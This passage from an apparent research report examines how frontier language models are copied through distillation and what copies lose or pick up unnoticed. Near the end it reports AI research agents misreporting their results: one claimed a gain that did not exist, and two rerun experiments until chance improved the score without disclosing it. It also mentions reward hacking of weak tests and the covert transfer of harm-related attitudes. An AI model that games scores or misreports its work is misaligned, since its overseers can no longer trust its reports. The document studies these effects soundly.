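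| Automated research | 46.1 | 38.3 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 25% |
| General | 39.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 | 52% |
| Visual design | 36.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 85% |
| Average | 45.3 | 54.2 | 59.8 | 80.7 | 41% |

The student recovered 41% of the gap on average, but much of that gain did not need a teacher. Practice alone raised the average by 8.9 points, and the teacher added another 5.6. Another comparison model, trained the same way but on its own unaided successes, scored 52.1, which was 7.7 points below the student. The teacher therefore accounts for between about two-fifths and just over half of the 14.5-point gain. On the general tasks, practice alone did slightly better.

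The researchers also tested whether the content of the advice mattered. When they deleted only the adviser's replies from the successful records, the average fell from 59.8 to 56.9. When they replaced those replies with ones from a different task, it fell to 54.6, roughly the level of practice alone. The student was therefore learning from what the adviser had written about the task, not just from having more successful attempts to study.

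The final test has to exclude the teacher, because a student can score well by using the teacher's advice without having copied its capability. One version of the student learned to consult the teacher but skipped the training that turned the advice into independent skill. With the teacher available, it scored 62.4, slightly better than the 61.4 of the student trained with the full method. Without the teacher, it dropped to 47.5, barely above where it began, while the fully trained student fell only to 59.8 because it had copied some of the teacher's capability.

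Coding copied less well than the other skills in this experiment. The student closed only 19% of the gap, and half of its 9.4-point improvement came from practice alone. It gained about five points on each of two outside tests, rising from 23.1% to 28.0% on work at a computer terminal and from 11.2% to 16.5% on software repair. The K2 team's far larger model gained 24 points on the full version of the terminal test when it learned from other laboratories' agents, so the student's small size and short training probably explain much of the difference. Coding may copy well only to large students.

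The training method also makes a large difference. Luo and colleagues tried five other published ways to learn from a teacher's text, and all of them produced lower average scores than practice alone. One version reduced the student's average from 45.3 to 15.5. Luo and colleagues designed the winning method, the practice-only comparison and the set of tasks, so other researchers might find smaller differences. They also used only one teacher, and their students had at most 9 billion weights.

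### What happens when the steps are hidden

Student models that learn mathematics only from a teacher model's final answers do very badly. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares them with students that learned from the teacher's full reasoning traces, using GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

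| Student | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 5.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 6.1% | 44.2% | 10.4% |

These figures probably exaggerate the value of the teacher's traces, because a student trained on answers alone learns to reply without working anything out, which suppresses whatever reasoning it could already do. A copier could avoid some of that damage by letting the student produce its own steps, and the R1 experiments showed that a model can improve by practising on problems with checkable answers. The paper also tests traces that the teacher's owner has rewritten to make them less useful for training. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 13.6% on GSM8K after training on those traces, only slightly better than with answers alone.

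Hiding the reasoning has a smaller effect on agents, whose actions remain visible. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student trained with the teacher's full written reasoning succeeded on 41.5% of tasks in WebArena, a test that uses realistic websites. With the reasoning removed, the student succeeded on 33.6%, so the teacher's actions alone were enough to produce a fairly capable student.

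Training the student on truncated reasoning worked worse than training it on none. Its success rate was 31.0% when the researchers cut each passage of reasoning to 500 characters, and 26.8% at 250 characters. They suspect that the student learned to break off in the middle of a thought. The result is stronger evidence against truncating reasoning than against summarizing it, because summaries form complete sentences.

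In the same experiments, the researchers also gave the teacher a larger thinking budget. Its visible reasoning did not get longer, and its student succeeded on only 24.4% of tasks. They think the teacher did more hidden reasoning and wrote down a condensed version, which would be similar to a provider summarising its model's reasoning. If so, a teacher that reasons more can still be worse for a student that sees only the summary.

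Yu and colleagues offer a possible reason why condensing is so harmful. In an experiment that used the teacher's word probabilities, they left out the 20% of tokens where teacher and student differed most. At the hundredth training step, this had cut the gain from distillation by about half, while leaving out a random 20% made almost no difference. If a few decisive steps contain much of what a student can learn, a summary that omits them could still read well but lose most of its value for training.

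None of these experiments tested the summaries that frontier developers now provide, so the size of the effect on today's closed models is unknown. The student in the study by Luo and colleagues learned from ordinary written advice and did not need the adviser's word probabilities or private reasoning trace. Hiding or summarising traces makes copying less effective but does not fully prevent it.

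## What a copy loses or picks up unnoticed

A student that learns mathematics or coding from its teacher's outputs may still lack much of what makes the teacher useful. It can also pick up tendencies that nobody meant to teach it. Developers can easily miss both, because they mostly test a student on the skill they wanted to copy.

### The first imitators of ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers from public sources. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than their own base models, and sometimes did worse.

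The students had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, fell unless the training examples covered that kind of question.

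| Training examples | Student with 7 billion weights | Student with 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the factual examples closed 64% of the gap for the larger student.

Results since 2025 have overturned the finding on coding and problem solving. DeepSeek's best student, for example, closed most of its gap to R1 in competition mathematics. But Gudibande and colleagues had also said that doing better would take far more and better examples or more capable base models. Later developers had both, along with long reasoning traces. The findings about style, and about facts that the examples don't cover, have held up much better.

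### Facts that a student has no room for

A model can solve a new equation by working through it, but it has to use some of its weights to store the year a small museum opened, because it can't work that out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. A founding year takes about nine bits, even if the model can already guess the era.

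Li tested models on about 1,300 questions that ranged from famous facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. A model ten times larger scored about 15 percentage points higher. Among models of the same size, newer ones gained only about a tenth of a point per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while their scores on the GPQA science test rose by about two points per month. Many of the newer models probably learned from other models' outputs. If so, distillation has improved small models' reasoning without increasing their knowledge of obscure facts.

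Training data matters too. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list real scholarly references on 24 topics. Model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skill in a controlled experiment. The facts were tables of random digits, so knowing one entry was no help in guessing another. The skill was combining several lookups in the right order. Student models solved 79% of problems whose structure was new to them when their teacher had the skill, compared with less than 1% when it did not. When the teacher knew extra tables, its students answered only 13% of simple questions about those tables.

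The same pattern held for real questions. On 809 questions about recent facts, the teacher scored 84.6%, but distillation lowered the student's score from 11.3% to 9.6%. In competition mathematics, where a different teacher scored 43.8%, distillation raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

Much of this difference came from the training formula. The student wrote its own answers, and the training adjusted its word probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

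*D*(*S* ‖ *T*) = Σᵥ *S*(*v*) log [*S*(*v*) / *T*(*v*)]

Here *S*(*v*) and *T*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v*. The formula weights each token by the student's probability, so training hardly raises the chance of a correct answer whose probability under the student is close to zero. When the researchers swapped *S* and *T*, recall of the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

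A customer who sees only text can't compute either version, but ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers works much like the second, because it raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote. Facts can therefore be copied from plain answers, as they were in the Natural Questions experiment, though the copier has to ask for each one. A student can apply a method to problems it has never seen, but learning when one museum opened doesn't help it work out when another did.

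Distillation can also slow the learning of facts from ordinary text. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) found this in a student model with a billion weights that had already finished its broad training. By then the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most certain and only 5% of those on which it was least certain, so the remaining facts were mostly ones the teacher could not teach well. When the student learned from the teacher only where the teacher was confident, and from the original text elsewhere, it kept about 97% of the factual recall it would have had from training without a teacher. That method also needs the teacher's word probabilities.

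Learning to reason can also help a student retrieve facts it already had, as the *LIMO* student's gain on GPQA suggested. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5 store 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Thinking first reduces those failures to 11% or 12%, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that weaker models benefit more. Thinking helps little with facts a model never stored. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used about twenty times as many tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose by only 4.6 points.

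This loss is a much smaller obstacle for a rival with a large base model. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests how completely models recall rare facts and ranks the open-weight Kimi K3 first, ahead of every closed model. A rival could start from a model like that, or give a smaller one a search tool. The loss matters most to someone who needs a small model that works offline.

### Reliability and calibration

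A student model's gains may not extend to harder tasks. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a larger Qwen model's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. The smaller model's score on new science questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 37% to 55%, and it improved almost as much in subjects outside science. But its score on the harder GPQA questions rose only from 35% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

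Students also seem to learn what long, careful reasoning looks like better than they learn when a problem needs it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measures how closely a model's effort matches the demands of a problem. The average correlation fell from 0.53 before reasoning distillation to 0.34 afterwards. The distilled models also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, which makes a copy more expensive to run.

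Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model,

Pr[correct | stated confidence *p*] = *p*

so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A teacher's answers show a student how to sound sure, but they don't show it which facts the teacher knows and the student doesn't. Gudibande and colleagues warned that imitating a more knowledgeable model can therefore train a student to guess. Their own students sounded more authoritative as their factual scores fell, although tone is only a rough substitute for stated confidence. In Tang and Yang's experiment, a student that had failed to learn the new tables still set out its working in perfect form, but wrote 0135 where the right value was 8135.

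*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which calibration did not automatically pass from the teacher model to the student. It gives no figures for language models, so the size of the loss in current students is uncertain.

Wang's main argument is about what a test score can prove. Let *m* be a student's score on the main test and *c* some other capability that matters in use, such as calibration. Developers often reason as if

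*m*(student) ≈ *m*(teacher) implies *c*(student) ≈ *c*(teacher)

but this doesn't follow. Training makes the student resemble the teacher only in what the examples show, and a test checks only what its questions measure. Wang's clearest example is a study of distilled code models, which rewrote test programs in ways that should have made no difference. It found differences in behaviour of up to 62% between student and teacher that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. Under deliberate attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers' did. These are worst cases from one kind of model, but they are enough to show that the inference can fail badly.

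Wang accepts that distillation has always traded some quality for a smaller model, and that a student may differ from its teacher by being better, and asks only that developers name the losses that matter for the intended use and measure them where they can. By the same reasoning, failing one test isn't enough to dismiss a copy. Someone who wants working code and can run it to check may not care whether the model is well calibrated, but a hospital would care a great deal.

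### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then favoured the same animal. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this worked as long as the teacher and student shared a base model.

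A simplified version of the theory shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and its weights then changed by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any text now differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step of size *η* changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

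Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the student tends to move in the same direction as the teacher did, whatever the text is about. If the two models started from different weights, nothing guarantees this.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference for an animal without a shared start, but that the effect is much rarer and weaker. Students counted as affected if they came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students were affected, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% were affected, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different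 models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

A rival's base model rarely shares a starting point with a closed frontier model, so number sequences and similar data should pass on very little. The effect matters more for a company that distils its own models. Transfer between different models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's word probabilities, with a preference passing in 26 of 30 pairs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's exact one, so a check for the exact trait may miss the transfer.

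### Attitudes to harm in ordinary science answers

Tang and Yen tested a situation much closer to real copying. They made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harming people to get a job done, and one less willing. All three models then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

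Three smaller models from different developers were trained on these answers. They were then tested on ManagerBench, where a model running an operation has to choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model avoided the harm.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
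|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The gap between students of the two altered teachers was 15 to 28 points, compared with 31 points between the teachers. Repeating the training twice for the Qwen and Granite students gave gaps of 17 to 28 points. Two of the harm-accepting teacher's three students avoided harm slightly more often than they had before training, though much less often than students of the original teacher. The harm-avoiding teacher's students were also more cautious when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was general caution.

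The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model. The gap was 14 points for the Qwen student, 6 for the Ministral student and almost zero for the Granite student. Tang and Yen don't explain the difference. They gave their teachers strong and opposite attitudes, so someone copying a normal commercial model might see a smaller effect.

Reading the answers would not reveal the problem. Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, often ordinary words, where the two teachers would have chosen different ones. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for the Granite student. Having another model rewrite all the answers did not remove the gap. Later training on preferred and rejected answers made students avoid harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than students of the original teacher,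 by 13 points for Qwen and 7 for Granite.

### Whether safety training is lost

The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any, of the safety training" of their teachers. Its brief cites no experiment for this, but the reasoning is plausible, because a copier who collects only code or mathematics gives the student model no examples of refusing a dangerous request.

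Tang and Yen's results provide a partial test. They measured how often each student complied with harmful requests on two benchmarks, before and after it learned from the original Qwen3-32B. That teacher complied with 4.5% of requests on HarmBench and 29.1% on SORRY-Bench.

| Student | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | SORRY-Bench before | SORRY-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 21.0% | 34.1% | 48.9% |
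| Ministral-8B | 39.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 10.5% | 9.0% | 32.7% | 24.6% |

The Qwen student fits the Forum's warning, since it gained knowledge from its teacher and became more willing to help with harmful requests. The other two became less willing, and their improvements on SORRY-Bench are statistically significant. They had seen no refusals in training, but they may have picked up some of the teacher's caution from its science answers, or practice in reasoning may have helped them recognise harmful requests. Students can learn refusals directly when the examples include them. Gudibande and colleagues' students produced less toxic text as they trained on more ChatGPT conversations, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

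So the Forum's claim is too strong as a general description of distillation. But none of these experiments used long coding sessions, the case that worries the Forum most. Tang and Yen cite one study of agents, by Dang and colleagues, in which unsafe behaviour passed between different model families even after the researchers had cleaned the records of the teacher's work.

The claim is still a sensible assumption for someone planning against deliberate misuse. A student can easily lose the refusals it has learned. When Tang and Yen gave four of their students further fine-tuning meant to make them safer, compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from between 7% and 21% to at least 60%. This happened without anyone trying to remove the refusals, and a copier who holds the weights could try. The provider would also be unable to monitor the copy.

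## What a copier must still supply

A supervised fine-tuning dataset usually contains about a million examples, according to Nathan Lambert's August 2026 note *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, so a million good answers from a frontier model are roughly enough for that one stage of a new model's training. To turn the answers into a competitive model, the copier also needs a strong base model, tasks for the model to practise on, compute for the practice and for many experiments, and staff who know what to try.

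### A base model and something to practise on

A copier's results depend heavily on the base model, which is why the *LIMO* examples helped a newer Qwen model much more than an older one of the same size. But a good base model is free if another company has released one. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that even prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

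A copier who relies on such releases also depends on other companies' plans. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed and that Meta, which argued for open models in 2024, has since become less committed to them. The base model must also be large enough. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

Good tasks are harder to find. Somebody has to write the questions that the teacher answers, and Lambert says getting them is often the hardest part today. For reinforcement learning, each task also needs an environment. A coding agent needs a working copy of a program, a computer to run it on and tests that check whether its change worked. If the tests are poorly written, the model can learn to pass them without doing the job. The teacher's answers don't include any of this, but a copier can buy some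 of it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list bought environments among the things Chinese developers get from the United States.

Companies can also pay people for training data. Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, writes in the newsletter Interconnected that American data companies hire software engineers and consultants to label and evaluate data. He found no comparable industry in China, and one team told him that the local suppliers' work was poor. He therefore sees unauthorised distillation mainly as a quick fix for missing data. If he is right, a copier who lost access to the teacher model could eventually pay people to produce much of the data it had supplied. Xu expects a Chinese data industry to grow if there is demand, because the business is easy to enter. But his evidence comes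 largely from conversations on one trip, and the people he met had reasons to play down how much they needed American models.

### Why the student has to practise by itself

In reinforcement learning, a student model has to produce its own attempts, because another model's attempts contain choices the student would rarely make and leave out mistakes it does make. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, producing these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A copier can't avoid using that compute by collecting more outputs.

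But practice only works if the student sometimes succeeds. A common method has the student attempt the same problem several times and compares the scores. If attempt *i* scores *r*ᵢ and the group's average is *r̄*, the training signal for that attempt is proportional to

*r*ᵢ − *r̄*

When every attempt fails, every signal is zero and the student learns nothing. If the student succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

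1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A student that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 6% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in ten tries, the chance is 99.9%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which reinforcement learning might raise a model from solving 10% of its mathematics problems to solving 80%, but a model that solves none makes no progress.

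A few of the teacher's answers can therefore help a copier much more than their direct effect on its score suggests. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to use tools over several turns. When they started with reinforcement learning, the model struggled even to write valid commands, and its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there. When they fine-tuned it on examples first, the reward rose nearly to its maximum. A review, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), likewise concludes that fine-tuning is essential when a model doesn't know the task or rarely succeeds at it.

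The initial training can also go on too long. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained screen-navigation agents on one to five passes through example data before starting reinforcement learning. The agent with one pass started reinforcement learning with the lowest rewards but ended with the highest. The researchers think it had formed fewer fixed habits and so explored more. A copier may need only enough outputs to get its student started.

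The developer can also get the student started without a teacher, either by beginning with easier problems or by letting the student make many attempts, fine-tuning it on the correct ones and repeating. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model. This was less efficient than starting with examples, and the model's writing was odd in places, but it shows that a teacher's reasoning traces are not necessary. It is less clear how far this applies to long tasks with tools, where early successes are rarer.

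### How much of the gain comes from outputs

Lambert believes that copied outputs mainly give a student its initial behaviour. The developer then has to generate and filter more data and improve the model with extensive reinforcement learning, which he calls "a long, strenuous process". He thinks distillation is becoming less important because fine-tuning now provides much less of the improvement over the base model than it used to. He adds that open projects such as OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to update their methods to use stronger teachers, so a copier may lose little by switching to an open-weight teacher.

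A developer who already does reinforcement learning well can usually get a student model to its first successes. A better teacher does little to solve the developer's harder problems, which are finding varied tasks, stopping the model from cheating the scorer, and coping with attempts made by a slightly older version of the model while training continues.

Lambert has first-hand experience of this kind of training, but in his note he doesn't measure how much of a leading model's performance comes from each stage. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a small experiment that gives some support, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a teacher's solutions to 128 problems. Training the model to imitate the full solutions raised its average score by 3.0 points. Two forms of reinforcement learning, which guided the model with the solutions and gradually withdrew them, raised it by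 9.0 and 10.5 points.

The reinforcement learning also used the teacher's solutions, so the researchers are only partly right that the larger gains did not come from distillation. The experiment shows that practice can get more out of the same outputs. It was also a weak test of imitation, because the model memorised a single solution to each of a few problems.

Other results favour imitation. The K2 team's largest model and DeepSeek's 32B student both gained more from fine-tuning on other models' outputs than from reinforcement learning. Such cases are compatible with Lambert's account. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field where the teacher is far ahead, and gives the physics benchmark CritPt as an example.

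The gain measured at each stage of training doesn't show how much that stage contributed. Suppose a model scores 10% at first, 20% after training on a teacher's outputs and 70% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning supplied 50 of the 60 points. But if the model would have reached only 15% without the teacher, nearly all of the gain depended on the teacher's outputs. If it would have reached 65% anyway, the teacher saved some time and added five points. To find out which is true of a real model, a developer would have to train it at full scale both with and without the teacher's outputs. No developer has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

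Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could let a copier get close to a frontier model's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If so, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still fall short. The estimate is based partly on the R1 students, whose compute savings varied enormously between tests, and partly on two broader examples.

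The first is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. A standard approximation puts training compute at

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, so a sixth of the tokens means about a sixth of the compute. But Olmo 3's developers changed other things besides adding distilled data, and Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit. The other example is OpenAI's mini models, which plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from and do only slightly worse on many tests. OpenAI, however, owns the teachers and can use their word probabilities, which an outside copier can't.

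The estimate has another weakness, which matters more for a copier's budget. The evidence concerns the cost of training particular models, whereas companies spend most of their compute on experiments. If the final training run takes a fraction *f* of the total and distillation makes that run *s* times cheaper, the whole project becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If the final run takes a quarter of a project's compute and distillation cuts that run to a fifth of its size, the whole project still needs 80% of the original compute. Distillation could reduce the total several-fold only if it also replaced many of the experiments. It may replace some, since a developer with a good teacher model spends less effort working out how to produce good examples, but Epoch AI's figures don't measure this.

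Lambert and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. A student model could need several times less compute and still get most of its final score from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites Lambert when it says that copiers will probably still need their own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Rebuilding GPT-3 without its weights

GPT-3 provides what both sides of this dispute lack, a case in which somebody estimated the full cost of catching up. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but didn't release the weights. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how long others took to match it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first group to reproduce GPT-3 deliberately was at Meta, whose OPT-175B appeared after 23 months. Researchers could then download the weights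 of an equally good model, but only with Meta's approval.

The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

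Meta's OPT-175B cost about an eighth as much as GPT-3, the model it replicated, but Meta's knowledge of the method explains only part of the saving. Meta also used newer processors that could be up to six times as efficient. OpenAI's total compute spending was about four times the cost of its final training run, and Meta's was about three and a half times. If a published description removed most of the trial and error, Meta's ratio should have been much lower. Both totals are too uncertain to show whether it did, but they don't suggest that experiments became unnecessary.

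Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle for other developers, followed by expertise. Data was a minor one. On his estimates, the average project to build a model like GPT-3 spent 31 times as much on compute as on collecting the raw dataset, and 16 times as much as on salaries. The low salary bill doesn't mean that skill was unimportant, because a skilled team needs less compute. His model of the trade-off amounts to

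*Q* = *BU* / (*KDc*)

Here *Q* is the computation in the final run, *B* is the compute budget and *c* is the list price per unit of computation. *U* is the share of the processors' top speed the team achieves, *K* is total compute divided by the final run's compute, and *D* is the share of the list price the team pays. A leading laboratory might have *U* = 0.5, *K* = 2 and *D* = 0.3. A small, less experienced team might have 0.3, 5 and 0.63, which would give it about a ninth as much final-run computation per dollar. Part of that difference comes from owning computers instead of renting them, not from skill.

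Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 for about $2 million in 2022, but that four people with two years' full-time experience between them could have done it for about $10 million. Money can therefore make up for some missing know-how, as long as the team has enough experience to recognise what went wrong.

Google and DeepMind already had the compute, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and would improve so predictably with size. Publicity about GPT-3 did more than anything else to speed up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. Cottier also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, smaller models, tools and details of method each make the next model easier to build.

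These developers trained their models on ordinary text, so their costs are closer to those of training without a teacher model than to those of distillation. The 23-month delay is also a poor forecast for today's models. Frontier developers now publish much less than OpenAI did in 2020, which should slow imitators, but imitators can now start from strong open-weight models, which had no equivalent in 2020.

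### How ideas reach a rival

Knowing that something works can help a copier even when few details are public. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing the general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used perhaps half the training compute.

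Reasoning models spread at a similar speed, with several laboratories following OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces, which makes this case harder to interpret and weaker evidence than AlphaFold that rivals can move faster once they know something has been done.

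Published papers supply more of the details. Summaries in Interconnects describe how three developers ordered their training. The makers of MAI-Thinking-1 used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as science, fine-tuned one model on the specialists' traces and then gave it more reinforcement learning. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text and then applied reinforcement learning to text and images together. GLM-5 went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general behaviour. A rival learns from these accounts that several orders work, so it need not search for a single correct one, but it learns much less about the attempts that failed.

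An open-weight model lets a rival go further, because the rival's engineers can inspect the network's design, test changes to it and use it as a teacher. But some of the most useful knowledge probably still moves with people, as it did among the laser laboratories. Epoch AI notes that researchers move both from companies with more compute to those with less, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, and in the other direction. The richer companies pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

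Epoch AI doubts that this exchange of staff helps followers much more than leaders. That matters for predicting who will win a race, but a company trying to reproduce one capability still benefits from hiring someone who has built it, even if it loses staff of its own. More relevant to copiers, Epoch AI also argues that borrowed ideas haven't freed the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI from experimenting, since both still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. But some of those experiments may have been attempts to invent something new, and nobody has measured how much a single hire saves.

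### AI in place of experienced staff

A copier could also use a frontier model as a researcher and engineer, in place of some of the people it can't hire. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, an Epoch AI project that tested how well this works. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

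GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, or 35% on a more generous reading. However, the model's method slowed training considerably and seems to have come from older techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported a gain in its write-up. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither disclosed this properly. A copier without experienced staff would have trouble noticing these problems and might spend its compute on a method that does nothing.

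The follow-up tests are more relevant to a copier than the main one, because a copier often knows which method it wants. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, partly rebuilt SDPO and got the best score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the published gain even when given the paper. Implementing a known method was therefore difficult for these models, at least in this one case.

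Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the engineering less of a problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and spent less than half the money. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

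The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a very small sample. Still, the agents failed at things an experienced researcher would have done, such as judging whether a result was good enough and deciding when to start again.

AI does better when there is a fixed score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat skilled people at speeding up the training of small language models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those who used Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, but it suggests that newer models are saving engineers a lot of time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.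 Kirgis and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that this saved its researchers several weeks. But the agent worked inside a company that already had the computers, the training software and people who could check the result.

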